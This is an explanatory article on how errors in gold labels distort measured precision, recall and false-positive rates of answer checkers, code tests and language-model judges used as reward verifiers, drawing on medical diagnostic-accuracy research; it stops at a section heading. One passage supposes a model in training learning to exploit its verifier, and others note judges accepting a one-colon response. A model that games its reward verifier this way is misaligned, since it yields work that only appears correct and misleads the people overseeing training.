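# Correcting verifier precision and recall estimates for errors in the gold labels

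## What verifier precision and recall measure, and what a gold label is

A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects a language model's response. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict determines the reward for each response, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. Benchmarks also use verifiers to score free-text answers and measure a model's accuracy. Engineers measure a verifier's precision and recall by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which come from a source they trust more. Gold labels also contain errors, which affect the measured precision and recall. Medical researchers were the first to face the statistical problem of correcting for such errors, when they evaluated new diagnostic tests against older, imperfect ones.

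### Three kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it equals a reference answer, using string rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. An execution-based checker runs the response, usually a program that must pass a set of unit tests (small fixed inputs with known outputs). A model-based verifier, or judge, is another language model that grades the response, usually with access to a reference answer.

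*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released family of language models, describes a training run that used all of these. For mathematics, the team normalised each answer, compared it with the reference using SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, they ran test cases and tried both the share of tests passed and an all-or-nothing reward. For general chat, a language model gave a score between 0 and 1, using a reference answer when the data had one. Applying a cut-off turns that score into a yes-or-no verdict.

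Every kind of verifier makes mistakes. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives a case where SymPy rejected −4in against the reference −4ni because the symbols were in a different order and the i was typeset differently. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that a common checker can reject a right answer because of a trailing full stop, while another checker accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000. Unit tests can pass a program that fails on an input they don't cover. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

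### The two-by-two table and its rates

Three quantities need separate symbols. True correctness, Y, is 1 if the response really is correct and 0 if it is not; usually nobody observes it directly. The verdict, V, is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. The gold label, G, is the best available label of the response's correctness, again 1 or 0, and it may be wrong. The responses that carry both a verdict and a gold label form the audit set, and counting them gives this table:

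| | Gold label "correct" (G = 1) | Gold label "incorrect" (G = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts (V = 1) | a | b |
| Verifier rejects (V = 0) | c | d |

If every gold label is right, recall is a/(a + c), the false-positive rate is b/(b + d) and precision is a/(a + b). These quantities are defined using the true label Y, not the gold label G. Nearly all of them have different names in medicine.

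| Term | Definition | Medical term |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π | share of responses that are truly correct | prevalence |
| Recall, r | share of truly correct responses that the verifier accepts | sensitivity |
| False-positive rate, f | share of truly incorrect responses that the verifier accepts | one minus specificity |
| Precision | share of accepted responses that are truly correct | positive predictive value |
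| Youden's J | 1 − (1 − r) − f, which is r − f | Youden's index |
| Gold false-rejection rate, β | share of truly correct responses that the gold label calls incorrect | one minus the reference standard's sensitivity |
| Gold false-acceptance rate, α | share of truly incorrect responses that the gold label calls correct | one minus the reference standard's specificity |

If some gold labels are wrong, a/(a + c) gives only the apparent recall, which is what recall would be if every gold label were right. Apparent precision and the apparent false-positive rate are defined the same way. Apparent and true values can differ greatly.

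Precision differs from recall and the false-positive rate in one respect that causes a lot of confusion. It depends on how many of the responses were correct to begin with:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Take a verifier with r = 0.90 and f = 0.10, and give it 1,000 responses from a model at three stages of training.

| Base rate | Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses accepted | Precision |
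|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 720 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 0.97 |

A verifier's precision can change with the responses it grades, even if the verifier stays the same. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained one model on programming problems separately with a larger and a smaller judge. Both judges had recall above 90%, and the smaller had lower precision. But each judge graded only the outputs of the model it was training, so part of the gap in precision may come from the models rather than the judges. Separating the two effects would require both judges to grade the same responses.

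An audit set built with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses also can't give precision directly. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, make this point about studies that recruit patients and healthy controls separately. Because the investigator fixes the ratio of sick to healthy people, the positive predictive value can't be calculated directly from the data. With a balanced audit set, one can measure r and f, then put the base rate of the real stream of responses into the formula to get precision.

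Recall and the false-positive rate need not change with the base rate, but they can change if the mix of responses does, because each is an average over many kinds of response. Xin's tolerance bug is an example. The checker compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000. Out of 1,287 wrong answers that were each off by one, it accepted none where the right answer was below 10,000 and all of them where it was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% depends on that mixture of small and large answers, and on school problems with two-digit answers it would be zero. Pavlou and colleagues call the medical version spectrum bias. In their example, magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants looked 14 times as accurate in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier that works without a reference answer,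 whose true-negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the responses got stronger, which means its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Rates from an old audit set are therefore not a reliable guide for a much improved model.

Youden's J puts recall and the false-positive rate into one number. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often, and a negative value means that reversing every verdict would help. It also has a simple meaning in terms of what one can observe. The share of responses a verifier accepts is πr + (1 − π)f, which rearranges to f + Jπ. So if the base rate goes up by ten points, a verifier with J = 0.8 accepts eight points more, and a verifier with J = 0 accepts no more than before. (The same J measures how far random verdict errors shrink the learning signal in training.)

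The table has no row for a verifier that returns nothing. Xin tested a SymPy-based checker that gave a verdict on only 87.3% of its inputs and crashed on the rest. Counting a crash as V = 0 is reasonable, because a training loop that gives no reward after a crash in effect rejects the response. But a checker that crashes on every wrong answer of some type will then have a false-positive rate of zero for that type, which makes it look accurate. A report should therefore give the share of responses that got a verdict alongside the rates.

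### Two things called gold

The literature uses "gold" for two different things, and confusing them can invalidate an audit. In Xin's paper, a "gold answer" is an entry in the answer key that the verifier consults. For code, a test suite serves the same purpose. A gold label, in the sense of G above, states whether a particular response is correct.

Gold labels can come from people or from models. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that score software agents operating a computer, three annotators independently labelled each recorded session and wrote down their reasons, and disagreements went to more experienced reviewers. The labelling and checking took roughly 800 hours. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, instead used strong language models as "golden verifiers", because human labels for every response would have cost too much. They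 rank these models below an unattainable oracle that always returns the true verdict, and state that agreement with a golden verifier is not the same as correctness.

An audit can't detect errors in the answer key if its gold labels come from the same key as the verdicts. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 and the key has 11. A response that ends in 12 gets V = 0 from the answer checker. If the audit label also comes from a comparison with the key, the response gets G = 0 and is counted in cell d as a correct rejection. A response that ends in 11 gets V = 1 and G = 1 and is counted in cell a as a correct acceptance. Both verdicts are wrong, but the audit records both as correct. If the checker's comparison step is flawless, apparent precision and recall will both be exactly 1 even when a fifth of the key is wrong. Such an audit tests whether the checker compares answers properly,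 but not whether the accepted responses are correct.

It is easy to make gold labels that share the verifier's errors by accident. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) include a grading prompt that gives GPT-5 a question, a "ground truth answer" and a student's answer. Labels made this way are reliable when the student's answer is oddly formatted, but they inherit any error in the supplied answer. Another prompt in the same pipeline gives a model only the question and asks for every correct answer, which can expose such errors. In the programming experiments of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, the judge read the code and the unit tests and predicted which tests would pass, while the labels came from running those tests. If a wrong program passes all three tests for its problem, it is labeled correct, and a judge that predicts the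 test results accurately also calls it correct. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye acknowledge that passing a finite test suite does not establish that a program is right on every input.

*Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) describes a common arrangement for code, in which visible tests give the training reward and a hidden set is used for evaluation. Hidden tests catch a program that satisfies only the visible ones, but they would not reveal a misreading of the problem that went into both sets. Xin avoids labels by rewriting a reference answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, so any rejection must be a mistake. The study scored 307,420 verdicts this way. This method tests only whether the verifier recognizes answers equivalent to the key, so it cannot detect a wrong key. Real models also do not produce those rewrites in the same proportions, so the resulting rates do not carry over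 directly to an audit set.

### The same problem in medicine

Medicine calls the test under study the index test and the best available comparison the reference standard, or gold standard, a term borrowed from money and used in this sense since 1979. Doctors knew that the standard was often fallible, because certainty may need an autopsy and a study of living patients has to rely on a scan or a biopsy. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* notes that such a study can measure only how well the index test and the reference standard agree. Pavlou and colleagues call the resulting error misclassification bias or imperfect gold standard bias, and give the example of a study of chest scans for COVID-19 with a single PCR test as the reference. PCR can miss early infections, so an infected patient with a positive scan and a negative PCR result counts against the scan, just as a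 correct response with a wrong gold label counts against a verifier that accepted it. They also describe incorporation bias, where the index test forms part of the reference standard and so looks better than it is. An answer key shared by the verifier and the gold labels creates a similar problem. The remedies they list include adjusting the estimates with outside evidence about the reference's errors and combining several tests into one reference. Most of the known corrections for verifiers derive from this work, and they require the four counts. Among 114 diagnostic accuracy studies checked in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, fewer than one in five gave the full cross-tabulation, and a reader who has only the final ratios may be unable to recalculate them under another assumption about the reference.

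### Conditional independence

Much depends on whether the verifier and the gold label go wrong on the same responses. The usual simplifying assumption is conditional independence: once true correctness is given, the verifier's errors tell nothing about the gold label's errors. In symbols, for Y = 1 and for Y = 0 separately,

P(V = 1, G = 1 | Y) = P(V = 1 | Y) × P(G = 1 | Y)

The assumption is conditional on true correctness, so it concerns only the errors V and G make. They will still agree on most responses because both usually match Y.

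The independence assumption holds in the following example. Suppose 1,000 responses are all correct. An answer checker rejects the 100 that end in a full stop. A human annotator reads the mathematics but accidentally presses the wrong button on 40 of the 1,000, regardless of how they end. We expect both to be wrong on about 4 responses (10% of 4% of 1,000), and the annotator's chance of error is still 4% on the responses the checker got wrong. The assumption holds even though the checker's errors are completely systematic, because it is enough for one of the two to make errors at random, and the annotator does.

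Suppose one language model verifies 1,000 incorrect proofs and another supplies the gold labels. The verifier wrongly passes 100 of them and the labelling model wrongly passes 40. Both tend to pass fluent proofs that assert the hard step without proving it, so 35 of the labelling model's 40 errors are among the verifier's 100. The gold label is wrong for 35% of the proofs the verifier wrongly passes, compared with about half a percent of the other 900. The error rates are 10% and 4%, as in the full-stop example, so someone who knew only those rates could not tell the two cases apart. Here, the audit would record 35 of the verifier's 100 false positives as correct acceptances.

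When language models supply both the verifier's verdicts and the gold labels, their errors seem more likely to be shared than independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges, pooled, carry about as much information as two independent votes. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues averaged over three golden verifiers from different companies, but still warn that the three may share biases. In medical testing, Pavlou and colleagues explain that an imperfect reference can raise or lower estimates of sensitivity and specificity, depending on whether the two tests err in the same direction on the same patients or independently.

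## How wrong gold labels change the measured rates

When the verifier and the gold labels err independently, five numbers determine the rates an audit will measure: the base rate π, the verifier's recall r and false-positive rate f, and the gold labels' false-rejection rate β and false-acceptance rate α. A worked audit of 20,000 responses illustrates the effect.

### An audit of 20,000 responses

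Suppose 10,000 responses are truly correct and 10,000 are truly incorrect. The verifier has r = 95% and f = 1%, and the gold labels have β = 3% and α = 1%. The verifier accepts 9,500 of the correct responses. The gold labels are wrong for 3% of those (285) and right for the other 9,215. Because the errors are independent, the gold labels are also wrong for 3% of the 500 correct responses that the verifier rejects. Likewise, they are wrong for 1% of the incorrect responses that the verifier accepts and 1% of those it rejects.

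| | Truly correct, gold "correct" | Truly correct, gold "incorrect" | Truly incorrect, gold "correct" | Truly incorrect, gold "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 9,215 | 285 | 1 | 99 |
| Verifier rejects | 485 | 15 | 99 | 9,801 |

The people running the audit don't know which responses are truly correct, so they see only four counts:

| | Gold "correct" | Gold "incorrect" | Total |
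|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 9,216 | 384 | 9,600 |
| Verifier rejects | 584 | 9,816 | 10,400 |
| Total | 9,800 | 10,200 | 20,000 |

These counts give a measured recall of 9,216/9,800 = 94.0%, against a true recall of 95%. The measured false-positive rate is 384/10,200 = 3.8%, nearly four times the true 1%. Measured precision is 9,216/9,600 = 96.0%, against a true precision of 99.0%.

A wrong gold label doesn't change the verifier's verdict, so it moves a response from one column to the other within the same row and leaves the row totals correct. Of the 384 apparent false positives, 99 are real and 285 are correct responses that the verifier was right to accept. When f is this small, label errors easily outnumber the verifier errors we are trying to count.

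### The formulas

Apparent recall is the share of gold-correct responses that the verifier accepts. The gold-correct responses come from two sources: a fraction π(1 − β) of the whole audit set is truly correct and has the right label, and a fraction (1 − π)α is truly incorrect and has the wrong one. Under independence the verifier accepts a share r of the first group and a share f of the second. So

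apparent recall = [π(1 − β)r + (1 − π)αf] / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

The same reasoning for the gold-incorrect responses gives

apparent false-positive rate = [πβr + (1 − π)(1 − α)f] / [πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

Precision is simpler, since it concerns only the accepted responses. A truly correct one keeps its label with probability 1 − β, and a truly incorrect one gets called correct with probability α:

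apparent precision = precision × (1 − β) + (1 − precision) × α

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) give the medical versions of the first two formulas in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. Sherwin (2022) derives the same formulas from patient counts in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, and notes that Gart and Buck called the apparent rates co-positivity and co-negativity in 1966. When α and β are known, one can correct an audit by solving the equations for r and f.

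Subtracting the true rates makes the direction of the error visible. With J = r − f, and writing P(G = 1) and P(G = 0) for the shares of responses that the gold labels call correct and incorrect,

recall − apparent recall = (1 − π)αJ / P(G = 1)

apparent false-positive rate − false-positive rate = πβJ / P(G = 0)

In the audit above these differences are 1.0 and 2.8 percentage points. Neither can be negative if J is positive, which holds for any verifier that does better than chance, so independent label errors never raise measured recall or lower the measured false-positive rate. These errors bias recall only when wrong responses are labeled correct, and bias the false-positive rate only when correct responses are labeled wrong. Subtil and colleagues point out that if a reference never gives a false positive, the apparent sensitivity is exactly right, however many true cases the reference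 misses.

Apparent precision can be too high or too low, even with independent errors. By the formula, it is below the true value when true precision is greater than α/(α + β), and above it when true precision is smaller. With β = 3% and α = 1% the threshold is 25%, so most verifiers in use would look less precise than they are. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulates a case where apparent precision is too high. A classifier has recall and specificity of 80%, 10% of items are positive, and the reference labels get 10% of each class wrong. Out of 1,000 items the classifier flags 260, of which 80 are truly positive, so its true precision is 30.8%. The reference labels call 90 of the 260 positive, so its apparent precision is 34.6%.

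The precision formula has the same form as the earlier one for the share of responses a verifier accepts. When a language model grades another model's answers, that share is the accuracy a benchmark would report. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. This judge overstates the accuracy of models that are right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of models that are right more often. The paper corrects for this by estimating the judge's two error rates on a calibration set with human labels, which it treats as true. If the human labels contain mistakes, those two estimates are also apparent rates, and their bias carries over into the corrected accuracy.

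Measured against the gold labels in the 20,000-response audit, even a verifier that never made a mistake would have an apparent recall of 99.0%, a false-positive rate of 2.9% and a precision of 97.0%. An audit that treats the gold labels as perfect cannot show that a verifier is better than the labels. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration acknowledges this limit for diagnostic tests in its statistical guidance but does not suggest a correction.

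### The distortion depends on the base rate

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the base rate itself when the gold labels are perfect, but they do when the labels contain errors. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) warned that prevalence then matters for sensitivity as well as for predictive values. The table varies only π, with the same verifier and gold labels as in the worked audit.

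| Base rate | Apparent recall (true 95%) | Apparent false-positive rate (true 1%) | Apparent precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.0% | 1.3% | 88.7% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 94.0% | 3.8% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 94.9% | 21.1% | 96.9% | 99.9% |

At a base rate of 90%, truly incorrect responses are scarce, so mislabelled correct ones make up more than a fifth of the responses labelled incorrect. The verifier rightly accepts nearly all of these, but each acceptance counts as a false positive. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, find the same pattern for medical tests: as prevalence rises, measured specificity falls steeply below its true value, while measured sensitivity gets closer to its true value. Their intuitive explanation is that when nearly everyone is ill, a patient with negative results on both the test and the reference is increasingly likely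 to be ill and misclassified by both, and such double errors are rare.

Label errors can make a verifier used in training appear to get worse, because the base rate rises as the model learns. If a team audited the same verifier at the start and end of training, its apparent false-positive rate could climb from about 1% to about 21% even though the verifier had not changed. The team might then wrongly conclude that the model had learned to exploit it. Label errors may also explain part, though probably not most, of the rise in false positives that Gupta and Joshi report for stronger responding models.

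At low base rates, wrong gold labels mainly lower measured recall. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, report a hypothetical example of Valenstein's in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have 67.1%. If the test's errors are independent of the reference's, a drop this large requires about a third of the people whom the reference calls ill to be healthy. A reference that misdiagnoses only 5% of healthy people reaches that share when about one person in ten is ill.

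*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight language models as judges of the citations in research reports, measuring each judge's false-positive and false-negative rates against gold labels. The gold labels mark 79.3% of cited sources as relevant and 18.4% as supporting the claim. If, for illustration, the only label errors were that 5% of bad citations were marked good, a flawless judge would have a measured recall of 98.6% on relevance but 76.7% on support. If the only errors were instead that 5% of good citations were marked bad, the flawless judge's measured false-positive rate would be 20.2% on relevance and 1.2% on support. Comparing a judge's rates across the two tasks is therefore risky when the label errors are unknown.

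Some of the paper's findings are less sensitive to label error. All eight judges passed fewer citations on relevance (42.9% to 72.0%) than the gold labels did, and the paper concludes that the judges are too strict and would under-reward good citations in training. This conclusion could be wrong if the gold labels are too lenient. But for the true share of relevant citations to be as low as the most lenient judge's 72.0%, the gold labels would have to pass at least 26% of the irrelevant ones, so label error of a few per cent would not overturn the conclusion.

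### Shared errors push the other way

The calculations so far assumed that the verifier and the gold labels make errors independently. Suppose instead that the gold labels never reject a correct response (β = 0) but accept exactly the incorrect responses that the verifier accepts. With f = 2%, the verifier passes 200 of 10,000 incorrect responses, and the gold labels call all 200 correct. The verifier rejects the other 9,800, which are labeled incorrect, so its measured false-positive rate is 0/9,800 and its measured precision is 100%. Had the gold labels made the same number of errors independently, the measured false-positive rate would have been exactly 2%.

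In the 20,000-response audit, 400 gold labels are wrong, 300 on correct responses and 100 on incorrect ones. If the verifier's errors are independent of the gold errors, the verifier makes the same mistake on 16 of these responses, rejecting 15 correct ones and accepting 1 incorrect one. We can apply the same change gradually by increasing this overlap while keeping all the error rates fixed.

| Gold-label errors that the verifier shares | Apparent recall | Apparent false-positive rate | Apparent precision |
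|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 400 (independent) | 94.0% | 3.8% | 96.0% |
| 200 of 400 | 95.9% | 2.0% | 97.9% |
| 400 of 400 | 98.0% | 0% | 100% |
| True values | 95% | 1% | 99.0% |

In the middle row, the measured recall is better than the true recall, but the measured false-positive rate and precision are worse than the true ones. In the third row, all three measured rates are better than the true ones. That verifier also scores better than the flawless verifier, which had a false-positive rate of 2.9% and a precision of 97.0% against the same labels. Choosing between verifiers by their agreement with gold labels therefore tends to favour the one that makes the same mistakes as the labels.

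Subtil and colleagues put this into a formula by adding one term. Let Cov(V, G | Y) be the amount by which P(V = 1, G = 1 | Y) exceeds the product of the two separate probabilities, and let

C = π × Cov(V, G | Y = 1) + (1 − π) × Cov(V, G | Y = 0)

C is the fraction of responses that the verifier and the gold label both get wrong, minus the fraction expected by chance. Apparent recall is higher by C/P(G = 1) than it would be if the errors were independent, and the apparent false-positive rate is lower by C/P(G = 0). In the 20,000-response audit, recall switches from understated to overstated once there are more than 94 shared errors beyond the number expected by chance. The false-positive rate switches from overstated to understated once there are more than 282.

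C can also be negative. Most of the literature considers only positive dependence, but Subtil and colleagues think negative dependence is reasonable where two tests detect different subgroups of ill people. Negative dependence has little effect when the verifier and the labels are both accurate. In the audit above, it could remove at most the 16 shared errors, which would raise the apparent false-positive rate from 3.8% to 3.9%.

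### Two examples from medicine

Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give an example with invented but realistic figures. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have typhoid. Blood culture, the usual reference, detects only 100 of them but never gives a false positive. A new test detects 160 of the 200 (80% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800 (90% specificity).

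If the errors are independent, the new test detects 80 of the 100 patients whom the culture found, so its apparent sensitivity is the correct 80%. Storey and colleagues then give the two tests a correlation of 0.4 among the infected. The new test still detects 160 patients, but 96 of them are among the 100 that the culture found and 64 are among the 100 that it missed, so its apparent sensitivity is 96%. Its apparent specificity rises from 82.2% to 84.0%, still below the true 90%. With a different reference that is 85% sensitive and 85% specific, independent errors lower the apparent sensitivity to 51.0%. A correlation of 0.7 among both the infected and the uninfected raises it to 78.6%, close to the true 80%, but also raises the apparent specificity to 98.3%, well above the true 90%. A nearly correct figure for one rate therefore does not show that the other is nearly correct.

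Obradović's main case uses real data from the study behind the US emergency authorisation of BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. Measured against a PCR test, the antigen test missed 8.3% of infections in the interim results and 15.4% in the final ones. Obradović assumes, from other research, that PCR itself misses 10% of infections and gives no false positives, and estimates that the antigen test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%. With no false positives from PCR, the measured miss rate would equal the true one if the two tests' errors were independent. On those assumptions, then, the gap comes from infections that both tests miss. This probably happens because neither test can find virus if there is none where the swab was taken.

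Making the gold labels without looking at the verifier's output does not remove this problem. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of models that look for infection around tooth roots in X-rays, distinguishes a reference's accuracy from whether its makers had access to the data under test. An expert who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the X-ray provides an independent reference, but such scans are only 89% to 91% sensitive when checked against tissue. This kind of independence also does not guarantee conditional independence, since the two COVID-19 tests were run separately and still failed on the same patients.

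In an extreme case from Foody's simulations, a classifier has recall and specificity of 50%, no better than chance. The reference labels are 70% accurate and are wrong only on items that the classifier also gets wrong. At a base rate of 50%, the classifier's apparent recall and specificity are both 80%, which many people would consider decent.

### What the early papers established

Medical researchers had worked out most of this by 1990. Deneef (1987), in *Evaluating Rapid Tests for Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, studied quick tests for strep throat that were being compared with throat cultures. As Obradović summarises the result, a new test looks worse than it is if its errors are conditionally independent of the culture's, and can look better than it is if they are positively correlated. Deneef also concluded that a culture done in a doctor's office may be accurate enough for treating patients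 but not for judging a new test. Similarly, gold labels that are accurate enough for training may not be accurate enough for auditing a verifier.

Boyko, Alderman and Baron (1988) kept the independence assumption and used a case study to examine how the gap between apparent and true performance changed with prevalence. They advised against comparing two tests strongly suspected of being conditionally dependent, at least until better methods existed for estimating the bias.

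Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, argued that the distortions are predictable in direction and can be large even when the reference is very accurate. According to Obradović, Valenstein found that highly correlated errors make both sensitivity and specificity look better than they are, and that slightly correlated errors can bias them either way. Obradović objects that Valenstein neither proves the second claim nor defines "highly correlated". In Valenstein's numerical example, the new test errs every time the reference does, as in the 400-of-400 row above. The covariance formula gives the missing threshold, which is the exact amount of overlap at which the bias in each rate changes direction.

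Hawkins and colleagues are more sceptical that the direction of the bias is predictable. They agree that it is usually downward, but by following the reference's errors cell by cell, they show that these can push either rate up or down, or even cancel out. The two views conflict little, because the direction is predictable if you know how far the verifier's errors overlap with the gold labels' errors. But that overlap depends on true correctness, which nobody observes, and an audit's four counts don't reveal it either. A verifier with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 2%, twice the rate in the worked audit, would produce the same four counts as that audit (9,216, 384, 584 and 9,816) if it shared 116 of the gold labels' 400 errors.

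## Why a few wrong labels can hide the rate of rare false positives

Rule-based answer checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements that put their precision at 0.99 or more and their average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. When half the answers are correct, these figures imply a false-positive rate below 1%. If the gold labels are wrong more often than that, the measured false-positive rate mostly reflects errors in the labels.

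### A floor under the measured rate

When the labels' error rates are small and the base rate is not close to 1, the exact formula for the apparent false-positive rate reduces to

apparent false-positive rate ≈ f + βrπ/(1 − π)

The denominator of the exact formula is then close to 1 − π, and dividing the formula's πβr term by 1 − π gives the second term. The labels' false-acceptance rate α drops out because labelling an incorrect response "correct" removes it from the gold-incorrect group, and under independence the verifier is as likely to accept the removed responses as the incorrect ones that remain.

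The second term doesn't contain f, so the measured rate can't fall below it, however few false positives the verifier produces. Suppose π = 50%, α = β = 2%, r = 95% and f = 0.1%, with 20,000 responses. Of the 10,000 correct responses, 200 are labeled incorrect, and the verifier rightly accepts 190 of those. It wrongly accepts 10 of the 10,000 incorrect responses. The audit therefore finds about 200 apparent false positives among 10,000 gold-incorrect responses, a rate of 2.0%, or twenty times the true rate.

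If engineers cut the true false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the measured rate falls only to 1.91%. If they instead keep the true rate the same and make the verifier worse, lowering its recall from 95% to 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.90%. A team that required a measured rate of 1% or less could meet the target only with a verifier that rejected at least half of all correct responses. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows the same problem with two normal distributions. A cut-off that gives a 5% false-positive rate on noisy labels has a much lower true rate, so a judge's threshold set this way will be too strict.

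Something similar happened in a real audit of test suites. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with rewards based on the roughly three tests supplied with each task. Zhang checked the rewarded programs against about 105 extra tests per task, and in the main experiment 2,821 failed. Zhang examined all of these under written rules signed by a human adjudicator and confirmed only 1,342 as wrong (47.57%, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs the task did not allow, required a particular output convention or hit a resource limit. The confirmed share was 68.84% under the first version of the rules and fell as the adjudication found more faults on the gold side.

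Those original tests were fairly weak, so real false positives were common, but errors in the gold labels still roughly doubled the number of false positives counted. If the original tests had let through a tenth as many bugs and the extra tests had kept the same faults, only about 8% of the flagged programs would have been confirmed as buggy.

In image classification, label errors are also concentrated where good classifiers disagree with the labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which people have since relabelled. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong overall, compared with 61% among the images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label. Re-checking the flagged responses is therefore an obvious step, but it cannot by itself find the false positives that the gold labels also missed.

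### A larger audit set does not help

Collecting more responses reduces sampling error but not the bias from wrong labels. With 10,000 gold-incorrect responses, a measured false positive rate of 2.0% has a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%. With a hundred times as many responses, the interval narrows to between 1.97% and 2.03%. Neither interval contains the true rate of 0.1%, and the larger audit makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Omurtag and Fenton simulated a large number of patients to reduce the scatter in their estimates, but the measured specificity stayed far below the true value.

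A much smaller audit with better labels would be more useful. With 1,000 truly incorrect responses and perfect labels, a verifier with f = 0.1% would accept three or fewer of them in about 98% of audits, for a measured rate of at most 0.3%.

### How accurate the labels have to be

For the floor to be small compared with f, β must be well below f(1 − π)/(πr). The table gives this threshold for r = 95%. If β equals the value shown, the measured rate is about double the true one.

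| Base rate | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.95% | 0.095% |
| 50% | 1.05% | 0.105% | 0.0105% |
| 90% | 0.12% | 0.012% | 0.0012% |

Keeping the floor to a tenth of f means dividing these figures by ten, which allows one wrong label per 9,500 correct responses at a base rate of 50% and f = 0.1%. At a base rate of 90% and f = 0.01%, one wrong label per 85,500 correct responses is enough to double the measured rate.

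The requirement on gold-label accuracy is 81 times looser when 10% of responses are correct than when 90% are, so it helps to audit on responses that are mostly wrong, for instance by choosing harder problems. But the false-positive rate on hard problems may differ from the rate on other problems. Discarding gold-correct responses until the set looks balanced has no effect, because the gold-incorrect group still contains the same proportion of mislabelled responses.

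### An unchanged verifier can seem to get worse

The floor grows with the odds π/(1 − π), which rise quickly as a model improves during training. Suppose one label in 200 is wrong (α = β = 0.5%), and the verifier's r = 95% and f = 0.1% stay constant.

| Base rate | Measured false-positive rate (true 0.1%) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 0.57% |
| 70% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 8.4% |

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. This is sensible because real drift does occur, but the comparison is hard to interpret without some idea of β. A rough check is to plot the measured rate against π/(1 − π). If the error rates of the verifier and the labels stay constant during training, the points lie close to a straight line that meets the vertical axis near f. A line through the table's values at 50% and 90% meets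 the axis at 0.12%. With 20,000 responses per audit, however, the standard error of that estimate would be about as large as the 0.1% rate being estimated.

Label errors can't explain every reported rise in the false-positive rate. Gupta and Joshi cite a fall in a verifier's true-negative rate from 0.68 to 0.17, which comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 15 language models solved problems and then judged the solutions without seeing reference answers. The gold labels came from Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, with a language-model judge added to catch correct answers that Math-Verify rejected, which should lower β. If the false-positive rate had really stayed at 0.32 and the verifier accepted every correct response, three quarters of the strongest model's answers labeled incorrect would have to be correct. Even for a model that is right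 90% of the time, the labels would have to reject a third of its correct answers. That seems implausible, so most of the fall is probably real and comes from stronger models making mistakes that are harder to spot.

The evidence from medicine is more ambiguous. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence, and attributes such differences to variation between patient populations. An imperfect reference could produce slopes of that size even if the test's accuracy stayed the same. If the reference misses 10% of cases, a test with 95% sensitivity and no false positives would appear to lose 0.11 points of specificity for each point increase in prevalence when prevalence is near 10%, and 0.31 points when it is near 50%.

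### A simulation with labels from language models

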